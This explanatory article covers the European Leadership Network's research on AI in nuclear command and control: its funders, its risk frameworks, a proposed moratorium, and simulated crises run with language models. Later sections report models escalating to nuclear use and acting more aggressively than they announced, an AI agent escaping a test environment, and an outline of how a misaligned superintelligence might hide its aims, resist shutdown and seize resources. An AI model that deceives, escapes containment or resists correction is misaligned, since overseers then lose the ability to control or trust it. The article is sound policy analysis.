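# The European Leadership Network on AI in nuclear decision-making and strategic stability

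## The European Leadership Network and the question of AI in nuclear command

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based charity that works to prevent war in Europe, especially nuclear war. It brings together past, present and future European leaders, mostly from politics, diplomacy and the armed forces. Since 2020, its authors have studied how new technologies, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affect the systems nuclear-armed states use to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. Specialists call these systems nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

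### The organisation and its funders

The European Leadership Network (ELN) dates from 2011, and its *About* page traces its inspiration to a 2009 speech in Prague in which US president Barack Obama called for nuclear disarmament. Its scope soon widened to include unintended war, new military technologies and the lack of dialogue between states. The ELN had over 300 members in 2023 and over 450 by 2025. According to the ELN's *Our Network Structure*, the largest of its four core networks consists of senior political, military, diplomatic, civil society and business figures, and another prepares younger people for such roles. The ELN's staff, in London and Berlin, publish research, hold closed workshops and advise governments.

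The ELN has been a company since February 2011 but a registered charity only since June 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry. Its charitable objects commit it to impartiality. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, chairs the trustees. The ELN holds no formal policy positions as an institution, according to a notice it published with Alice Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), so the proposals in its reports are those of the people who sign them. Saltini had earlier been the network's research coordinator. The ELN published a similar notice with Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), stating that the opinions were the author's and did not necessarily reflect those of the network or all its members.

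Different funders paid for different parts of the AI work. According to the *Nuclear and New Technologies* page of the European Leadership Network (ELN), the first project, which began in 2020, was funded by the German Federal Foreign Office, the MacArthur Foundation, Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the study behind Saltini's 2023 report, which proposed a risk framework and a moratorium on high-risk models. The European Union supported the 2025 brief. Carnegie Corporation funds the project described on the ELN's *Firebreaks* page, in which the ELN helps two American partners devise limits on AI in nuclear operations.

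Grant totals give little indication of how much of this money went to AI. The MacArthur Foundation gave the ELN $1,829,600 in five grants between 2018 and 2022, one of them to bring new people into European nuclear policy. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *European Leadership Network* grant list includes $710,000 in 2021 and $1,172,000 in 2023, but at least one of the 2023 grants paid for a dialogue on de-escalating the war in Ukraine.

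The ELN depends on donors. According to the Charity Commission, all of its £1,267,560 income in the year to February 2025 came from donations and legacies. Donors can therefore influence which questions the network studies, but the funding record is not evidence that they influence its conclusions. The US State Department, for example, funded a report that urged nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, to show restraint. None of the funders the ELN names for these projects is an AI company.

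### From warning to launch order

The American system is the best documented, though much of it remains secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite estimates that it includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which also serve conventional forces. China has a simpler network with less Cold War hardware to replace, while India and Pakistan keep command hubs close to their political centres.

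In the first stage, early warning, infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, radars track the rising object, and aircraft with their own sensors fill gaps. In the United States an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. Part of this work is already automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks on operators' screens. AI could also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor before its readings cause an alarm.

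Officers in command centres must then assess what the alert means. Existing software calculates each missile's trajectory, point of impact and time to arrival, and analysts check the result against other intelligence. The main proposal for this stage is sensor fusion, in which AI merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture and helps to tell warheads from decoys. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for such technology in September 2026. Agahi argues that a model may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is an attack.

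The next stage, decision support, uses the assessment to produce options. Software at US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, already presents options and their likely consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments and to re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives. General Anthony Cotton, who headed the command in 2025, called AI central to modernising NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority.

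That assurance covers less than it seems to, because people who use automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. A president could keep full authority and still choose from options that a model had drawn up. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, makes the same point about conventional war, citing a case of false AI intelligence in the US military that came to light in September 2026.

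People make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can order their use, while India and Pakistan have command authorities led by their prime ministers. The principle that a person must take or approve this decision is called "human in the loop". The United States adopted it in its 2022 nuclear posture review, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no such official statement when Saltini wrote her 2025 brief, although Russian experts broadly agreed with the idea. She also noted that there is no simple way to verify these promises. They can also weaken over time. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found that a 2025 Chinese white paper had returned to a vaguer commitment to human control over "relevant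 weapon systems", without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones.

The last step is transmitting the orders. Once a person has decided, software composes an authenticated message. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites can reach submerged submarines, and relay aircraft replace the ground stations if an attack destroys them. AI could route messages around damaged or jammed links and help defend the networks against hackers. Some Russian experts have also discussed using AI to transmit launch orders semi-automatically, according to the survey of national debates in Saltini's 2023 report.

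It is hard to establish how much of this states have already built. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) believes that AI in nuclear command is used for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026). Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that states have begun integrating cutting-edge AI. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships, which concern research and model evaluation, show an interest in AI across the nuclear establishment, but they do not show that a language model is being used in the warning system.

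### Cold War automation and modern AI

The United States and the Soviet Union already used automation in nuclear command during the Cold War. They used it to plan the logistics of launch orders, to target and guide missiles, and to process radar data for early warning. One purpose was to give officials more time to decide whether to retaliate. Both governments found that automatic warning systems were prone to false alarms, and kept people in place to check the warnings.

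The software of that era was rule-based, meaning engineers specified in advance how it should handle each kind of input. A rule might trigger an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set threshold. Such a system works well only when events fit its rules.

Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with correlations that a program extracts from data. Deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, does this with many layers of simple computing units loosely modelled on neurons. Training adjusts the connections between these units. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a sequence. At sufficient scale, this training produces a model that can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are called frontier AI.

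Saltini argues that these systems bring problems the old ones did not have. They can "hallucinate", producing a false output with full confidence, such as a missile where there is none. Their billions of internal settings make it very hard to trace why a given output appeared, and an officer with a few minutes to act cannot investigate. They also give hackers new ways to break in. In February 2025 she judged them unfit for high-stakes nuclear use, but allowed that later research might remove some of the limits. Even with better models, developers will have little real data for training, because the world has had few nuclear crises, and will have to rely on simulated data.

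### Stability and escalation

Nuclear strategists judge a new technology largely by its effect on strategic stability, which Su and colleagues define as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Stability depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. If AI allowed one state to track another's mobile missile launchers, the second state might fear losing its missiles and build more, or plan to fire at the first warning. AI can therefore weaken strategic stability even when it is not part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). SIPRI (2025) adds that such non-nuclear military AI may shorten decision time, the time leaders have to respond to a warning.

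Analysts distinguish two ways a crisis can escalate without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. The standard example is a near miss on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, recount that the alert registered at the system's highest confidence level and that protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report it at once. Petrov correctly judged the alert false and did not report it as an attack.

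Inadvertent escalation begins when a state deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as a step towards nuclear war. In May 2025 India fired conventional BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at targets in Pakistan. One hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. The missile worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have removed the danger.

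The security dilemma is a slower process that runs alongside both. Measures that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then alarms the first. Saltini gives the example of AI that detects enemy movements faster and more accurately than before. Its owner may only want good warning, but a rival may still respond with cyber weapons to blind or deceive the system.

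### Two kinds of worry

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Misalignment, one of their central terms, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down such a system. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers argue that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction even if no one had connected it to a nuclear weapon.

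ELN writing on nuclear command shares some vocabulary with the debate about superintelligence. Saltini lists misalignment among the technical limits of current models and cites a simulation in which five of them tended to escalate conflicts. One model's output gave a desire for peace as the reason for a move towards nuclear war. People could have ignored that model's bad advice or switched it off, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that they could do neither. By July 2026 the two concerns were slightly closer. Gryazin's ELN commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration* cited an OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment as a reason for barriers around AI tools in nuclear command.

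Are the ELN's writers worried about the same thing as AI safety researchers? Do the ELN's proposed remedies, such as human control, longer decision time and strict limits on what AI tools can access, address both worries or only the older one?

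## 2020 to 2024: a risk framework and a proposed moratorium

The ELN's first project in this field, in 2020, studied how several new technologies, including AI, might together affect a leader's decision about whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2023 Saltini narrowed the question to AI in the command systems of five nuclear powers, and proposed that they keep the riskiest models out of the most sensitive functions.

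### Several technologies at once

Most earlier studies had examined one technology at a time. For the 2020 project, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed 75 English-language sources on the combined effects of several technologies. The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting company, used AI tools to analyse technological trends and built a worst-case scenario from those trends. Twenty former senior practitioners, including NATO secretaries general and military chiefs, then discussed how that scenario would affect someone making a nuclear decision.

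According to the European Leadership Network (ELN), participants in the discussion expected the new technologies to add uncertainty and shorten decision time, but also to bring some opportunities. They thought decision-makers understood the technologies too little, wanted to keep a human in the loop and were reluctant to change the decision process. The ELN took this as confirmation of its assumptions, but the confirmation is weak because the discussion started from a worst case and so could not show how likely any of these effects were.

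A later stage, funded by the German Federal Foreign Office, produced the Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework, a checklist for governments, in July 2024. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, explain that it covers six technologies: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, counter-space weapons, cyber attack, deepfakes and quantum technologies. They left out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speed. They argue that the six are more dangerous together than apart. Cyber attacks combined with deepfakes, for example, would make it harder for officers to tell whether a reported threat was real.

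The framework has three categories of risk. Technology-inherent risks, such as malfunctions or weaknesses that hackers can exploit, come from the technology itself. Operational risks come from the people who use it, and include automation bias and poor training. Strategic risks affect relations between states, for example when governments rush to deploy systems they have not tested. One type of risk can lead to another. For example, a false reading that an operator trusts too much could end in a crisis between two countries.

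The framework sets out four kinds of guardrail against these risks, each with open-ended questions for a government to ask itself. The examples below come from the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*.

| Kind of guardrail | What a state should do | A question for its self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Test NC3 systems for weaknesses that hackers could exploit | How does it carry out these tests? |
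| Awareness and training | Teach operators to question automated outputs | Does the training fit the conditions of nuclear command? |
| Best practice | Require human oversight in choosing nuclear targets | What safeguards ensure that people take part? |
| Pledge | Promise not to attack an adversary's NC3 | How clearly has it communicated the promise? |

A government can adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty, but it also assesses its own answers. The checklist sets no standard for a passing answer and nothing obliges a state to publish its replies, so the exercise may reveal gaps to the officials who carry it out but gives a rival little reassurance. The checklist also handles most risks one by one, although their combination was the reason for the project. The ELN left the combined risks to a planned digital tool for simulating high-level nuclear decisions. *Using digital twins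 to navigate uncertainty in nuclear weapons decision-making* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) later took up the idea of building computer replicas of real systems.

One of the framework's strategic risks, "control", concerns private companies that own technologies on which nuclear command may depend. The framework comes closest to addressing loss of control over AI in a guardrail on fail-safe mechanisms, which includes a question about how people would override an autonomous system that behaved unexpectedly.

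### What the five nuclear powers agree on

Saltini's 2023 study covered the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. The ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to study the debates in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Saltini used public documents to add the United States. Participants in a first workshop compared the studies. At a second, experts from all five countries and from private companies took part in two tabletop exercises and worked on recommendations.

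She found that all five saw value in AI for early warning, intelligence, decision support and resilient communications. They also all feared that operators would trust false or tampered data and that a rival would adopt advanced AI first. None considered a fully automated nuclear decision acceptable, although she had to infer this partly from documents that do not mention nuclear weapons.

The five meant different things by keeping a human in the loop. The American commitment of 2022 applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Britain and France joined a working paper with similar wording, but in its own defence AI strategy Britain promises only that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), Lin (2025) shows that such a promise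 might require very little, because a leader whose only information came from software would still be in political control. Even with the American wording, he finds it unclear whether the loop includes the assessment of early-warning data.

China's official documents stressed human control of weapons but did not specify nuclear ones. Its joint statement with the United States in November 2024 partly filled this gap. Russian experts still debated how large the human role should be. Oleg Shakirov, who presented the Russian debate at a panel in March 2024, recommended that the P5 write a common glossary, according to *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), a summary by VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that co-hosted the event.

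France's position was hard to determine because its officials said so little. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found no official document that directly addressed AI in NC3. She writes that officials considered the technology immature, and that many felt talk of AI spoiled the "purity" of nuclear deterrence. She describes two attitudes that lead to silence, one that AI is too dangerous to discuss and the other that nuclear command is so sensitive that AI will never enter it.

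Doctrine also affects what each state might want from AI. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times and needs secure links to it. Russia regards an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for nuclear use, so it wants a network that could survive such an attack. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which would favour AI for warning and retaliation. Some analysts, though, suspect that it is moving towards launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. These are largely Saltini's inferences from doctrine, and they are little evidence of what any government has built.

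### Two tabletop exercises

In the exercises, participants worked through crises in which they believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. Saltini reports five observations:

1. AI added to the flood of data, and many participants chose traditional systems over AI, both for early warning and for data analysis.
2. People were readier to accept AI's advice when it matched what they already believed. A leader inclined to escalate would welcome an aggressive recommendation, and a cautious one would ignore it.
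3. Some participants, notably younger ones, tended to trust AI's outputs.
4. Participants wanted to understand the reasoning behind an output, since they could often judge a system's reliability only after the crisis had passed.
5. They valued separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data sources.

Saltini gives no numbers for participants or their choices, so these are ideas to test rather than measurements. The first and third are in tension. If experience with older systems explains the preference for them, that preference may fade as a new generation takes over. The ELN had already noticed in its 2020 project that younger experts and former officials had different expectations of new technology.

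### Rating the risk of a model

Saltini proposed a framework for rating a model before a state puts it into NC3. Five measures describe the technology. Transparency is how well people can understand how the model reached an output, and generalisability is the range of tasks it can handle. Performance is how well it does on standard tests of those tasks. Scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers confident false outputs, vulnerability to hackers, and alignment with human values and control.

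She counted performance as a risk. She reasoned that larger and more capable models bring new dangers because people understand them less and give them more to do.

The rest of the framework concerns how the model is used within NC3. Its impact has four levels: low for monitoring equipment, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for identifying targets and very high for autonomous retaliation. Its autonomy has three degrees: light automation of a single task, semi-autonomous operation in which people take the crucial decisions, and full autonomy.

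The table applies the framework to two systems. Saltini assigned the impact levels herself; the other entries follow from her definitions.

| Measure | Software that chooses communication paths | Language model that suggests courses of action in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | High if it follows written rules, lower if it uses deep learning | Low |
| Generalisability | One narrow task | Very broad |
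| Performance | Easy to test: messages arrive or they do not | Hard to test: experts may disagree about the right answer |
| Scalability | Probably limited | High |
| Reliability | Main concerns are delays and hacking | False outputs, hacking and misalignment |
| Impact within NC3 | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Light | Semi-autonomous |

The second system is clearly riskier, but the framework yields no numerical score. Saltini suggested that states could develop one. Until they do, it is unclear how to rank harder cases, such as an accurate but opaque model for analysing sensor data. The autonomy scale also has flaws. Software that reroutes messages without human approval counts as light automation because it does a single task, but also as full autonomy because no person intervenes. A model that only gives advice gets a middling rating even if the leader has no other basis for a decision.

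At the March 2024 panel, some participants objected that any such mapping soon goes out of date. Saltini replied that states could apply the same measures to future systems. That is a fair answer for models inside NC3, but the framework rates a model by where a state installs it, so it would leave out a misaligned model with no nuclear role.

### Reliability in 2026

Saltini judged that the language models of 2023 made too many errors for nuclear command. The best models have since improved greatly, and some have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but they still make mistakes that a child would not.

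In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 simple questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. The least consistent model scored 18.6%. Saltini had expected reliability risks to grow as models advanced, but on this evidence stronger models are more consistent, though still not consistent enough for a task in which one error could be catastrophic.

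Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. One question asked how many coffee mugs in the foreground had no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning time helped far less with such questions than with text questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. Both benchmarks test general-purpose models on everyday perception, and a specialised detector working on infrared data might do much better.

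A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models, and the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the school mathematics problems it had first solved. An officer who phrased a question differently from the engineers who tested the system could get a different answer.

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a detector must classify 10,000 events a year, such as test launches, fires and reflections of sunlight, and that one real attack occurs in a century. Suppose also that the detector is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the event is an attack.

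Over the century it classifies a million events. It almost certainly detects the attack, and it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, or ten a year. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ [(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.999999)] ≈ 0.001

The detector's makers could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate, yet only one in a thousand of its alarms would be real. At 99.999% accuracy, it would still raise about ten false alarms in the century, and one alarm in eleven would be real.

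Requiring two detectors to agree helps more. Two of the original detectors would together produce about one false alarm in the century, so half of their joint alarms would be real. This works only if they make mistakes independently, which is the point of the exercises' fifth observation. Two models trained on the same simulated data might fail together. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. The system reported an attack, and people had to look for evidence outside it. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies everything a real attack would.

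In a crisis, the same alarm is more likely to be real because an attack is more likely. If one event in a thousand were an attack, half of the first detector's alarms would be real. Someone has to judge that starting probability from the political situation, possibly within minutes, because it cannot be calculated from the detector's accuracy.

### The proposed moratorium

Saltini concluded that the P5 should stop integrating high-risk models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where failure would do the most damage. The pause would not affect communication routing. In the full report, it lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved, but on the ELN's web page for the report, it lasts until states agree on a comprehensive risk framework. States could meet the second condition without the models becoming any more interpretable.

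The first condition may be impossible to meet because, as Lin notes, people generally cannot turn an advanced model's internal settings into rules they understand. The proposal also gives no test for "entirely". States screen, train and supervise the officers who handle nuclear weapons, but do not require them to be completely interpretable. Taken literally, the moratorium would probably be a permanent ban, which some of its supporters might be happy with.

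There is still a good reason to ask for interpretability as well as high test scores. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives a false alarm less than once in a million events, engineers would need about three million tests with no false alarms. Most of these would be simulations, which would leave out whatever the engineers had failed to imagine. Knowing why a model raised an alarm would reveal some faults that testing missed. It might be more workable to require that engineers can trace each alarm to the sensor readings behind it and that an officer can check those readings in time. In *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Saltini (2023) urged Britain to keep investing in interpretability research.

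Verification is harder because satellite images can show a state building silos and submarines, but not what software its command centres run. Lin argues that inspectors would have to view the code actually running, and that a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Saltini proposed that states report their plans for managing AI risks at NPT meetings and create a joint laboratory to test systems by attacking them. These measures might build confidence, but they would not reveal a system that a state chose to hide.

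A defender of the moratorium can reply that it depends less on verification than a limit on missiles does. Secretly building extra missiles may give a state an advantage, whereas secretly letting an unreliable model advise its president mainly endangers that state and everyone else. Lin himself recommends this kind of restraint, which each state can exercise alone. But this argument assumes that governments believe the models are unreliable. Saltini warned that fear of falling behind could push states to adopt unproven systems, and this temptation grows as models improve.

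Lin's other objection is that states would forgo useful capabilities. He mentions predicting when parts will fail, planning missile routes before a conflict and combining data from sensors. AI might also resolve conflicting warning signals faster, which would give leaders more time. Much of this falls outside a moratorium on high-risk models in the most sensitive functions. The clearest case inside it is a language model recommending action during a crisis, and there Lin's own criteria lead to the same conclusion as Saltini's. He considers an application safer when mistakes matter little, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer and the rest of the system can work without it, and crisis advice fails at least the first three of these tests.

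The moratorium's main drawback would be in intermediate cases, such as a model that spots preparations for a launch, which Saltini rates as high impact. If the model worked, excluding it would deprive leaders of early and perhaps calming information. A state could run such a model alongside its existing system for years without using it in real decisions, and record every disagreement between the two. Saltini did not define integration precisely enough to settle whether such a trial would break the moratorium.

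## 2025: existential risk and frontier AI enter the discussion

In 2025 several ELN writers disagreed about whether AI itself could threaten human survival. One considered fears of an AI takeover mostly baseless, while another named "rogue AI" alongside nuclear war. Saltini's February policy brief, the first publication of the year, still focused on nuclear command but treated misalignment as a danger in that setting.

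### Misalignment as a technical limit

Saltini names four limits that make deep-learning models unfit for nuclear decisions: unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to hacking and misalignment. In her 2023 framework, alignment was one part of reliability. She now treats it separately and expects it to matter more as models become more capable.

The brief also sets a rule that the failure of an AI system must never have catastrophic consequences. A model that searches satellite images for missile launches would break this rule if it were opaque, vulnerable to hacking and the only source of warning, because one false output could start a war. The same model might be acceptable if its makers had largely fixed those weaknesses and it ran alongside an independent warning system. This rule is easier to apply than the moratorium she proposed in 2023 because it doesn't require the model to be fully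 interpretable first.

But engineers can limit the damage from a failure only if they know where the system's influence ends. Saltini admits that this is hard to determine, since AI in intelligence or conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3. The rule also assumes that the system stays within the role its owners gave it.

Saltini wanted the European Union to lead talks on such thresholds because no international forum was devoted to AI in nuclear command. Governments discussed frontier models at the AI Safety Summits, which did not focus on military uses, and discussed military AI at separate meetings. The United States had removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Unnamed American officials told her that some prospective signatories feared the passage would make nuclear weapons look legitimate.

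### Language models in simulated crises

Saltini's example of misalignment comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had eight copies of one language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

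All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes, while for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 such strikes were between 0.13% and 0.21% of actions. For GPT-4-Base, the figure was about 7%. This is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues say it does not represent the models that companies release.

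Saltini does not say which model gave peace as its reason for moving towards nuclear war. She adds in a note that the researchers tested the models "out of the box" and that developers could probably train them to behave differently, though their behaviour in unfamiliar situations would remain hard to predict.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how easily the behaviour can change. They ran a simpler version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but ten runs per setting of one small model are weak evidence for such a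 broad conclusion. The de-escalation instruction was also under fifty words long, and a different instruction of that length might increase escalation.

Newer models were no more peaceful. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the game's accident rule replaced a less extreme move by GPT-5.2.

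GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a real nuclear crisis would have a deadline, and a model that passed safety tests without one might behave quite differently when leaders had minutes to decide.

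*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got much milder results from single questions. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about crises, and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unclear how much more consistent people would be.

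Why did Payne find nuclear use in 95% of games and Jensen and colleagues in under 2% of answers? Part of the difference is what they counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A seemingly low rate per answer would therefore produce nuclear use in almost half the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, in which a rival hit back, every game had a winner and one leader was described as tolerant of risk. Language may matter too. Citing research on the question that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates, Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

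These experiments are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could escape human control. In Payne's games, Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, but the rules allowed bluffing, and no model tried to stop the researchers from ending the game.

### A network on existential risk

The ELN had meanwhile set up a group, New European Voices on Existential Risk (NEVER), to look at threats to humanity more broadly. The MacArthur Foundation paid for its first two years, and it recruited 39 mostly young specialists in nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and new technologies. According to its *New European Voices on Existential Risk* page, the ELN started the group because the nuclear policy field was shrinking and much of its thinking was "stuck in 20th century paradigms".

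Through its NEVER network, the ELN formed links with people who worry about superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord, known for his work on existential risk, spoke at the network's first meeting. One member, Konrad Seifert, had co-founded the Swiss branch of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. But nuclear command was prominent in the network's discussions of AI. The European Leadership Network's *NEVER* (2023) page describes a July 2023 meeting at which Saltini spoke first, about AI and the nuclear policies of the five powers. The AI episode of the European Leadership Network's *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* (2024) also began with Saltini, who discussed false outputs and hacking.

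The network's policy handbook came out in March 2025. Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, in *How to save the world*, cover nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, and the contributors do not agree about AI:

- Arthur Duforest, who had worked on AI at NATO's science and technology organisation, writes that fears of an AI takeover "probably remain vastly unfounded". He thinks they distract people from the harm that language models can already do, for example by spreading distrust.
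- The part on emerging technologies, apparently by Ezgi Yazicioglu, says that powerful AI with objectives misaligned with human values could cause unintended harm, and calls this potential "a significant existential threat".
- Rebecca Donaldson worries that humanity's existence could depend on a few laboratories voluntarily following good practices that nobody has yet worked out. She means companies that synthesise DNA as well as AI developers, and her main fear is that people will use both technologies to make a deadly pathogen.
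- Sir Adam Thomson, the ELN's former director, says that perhaps only China and the United States could currently produce "rogue AI". He considers competition between great powers the main cause of existential risk.

Thomson's diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. A government or company that fears losing a race has less time for safety tests, but a developer without rivals could also build a system it did not understand. Ending the competition would therefore not solve the problem, though it would give researchers more time to work on it.

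### The argument about superintelligence

None of the handbook's contributors explains how AI could escape human control. The argument that AI safety researchers make goes roughly like this:

1. Companies may build AI that outperforms people at AI research. It could then help to design its own successors, and progress towards superintelligence might become very fast.
2. Developers do not write a model's goals into it line by line. They train it until it behaves well in tests, and they cannot yet reliably read from its internal settings what it has learned to pursue.
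3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system keeps running and has more money, computers and influence. A misaligned system could therefore have a reason to resist correction, even if nobody had trained it to do so.
4. People can switch off today's models. A system far better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion might hide its aims until they no longer could.
5. It might then use the world's resources for its own purposes, with human extinction as a side effect.

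*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should respond to superintelligent AI, treats a rival's loss of control over a powerful AI as a threat to other countries' survival. It describes "omnicide", the killing of everyone, as the worst foreseeable outcome of a crash programme to build superintelligence.

The second step has the most support, and Saltini makes much the same point in discussing opacity. The fourth is the hardest to test, because nobody has built a superintelligence. A critic can accept that models are opaque and often misaligned and still doubt that one could outwit every government and company trying to stop it. Great intelligence alone would not provide factories, electricity or reliable information about the world.

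### Three pathways to catastrophe

ELN authors also use the term "loss of control", but not always for this scenario. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, warns of a loss of control that leads to the unintentional use of nuclear weapons. A superintelligent system would not need nuclear weapons and might instead use cyberattacks, engineered diseases, or people it had paid or deceived.

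| Pathway | Example | ELN authors who address it | Would keeping AI out of NC3 help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error inside NC3 | A warning model reports an attack that is not happening | Saltini, Duforest, Jones | Yes, directly |
| AI-enabled attack or deception from outside | Hackers use AI to feed false data into a warning system | Saltini, Duforest, Jones | Only partly, since older software can also be hacked |
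| Superintelligence that needs no nuclear weapons | A system takes over computers and resources and resists being shut down | Yazicioglu and Thomson, briefly | No |

Donaldson's engineered pathogen fits none of these, because people would be using AI to cause the catastrophe and no nuclear system need be involved.

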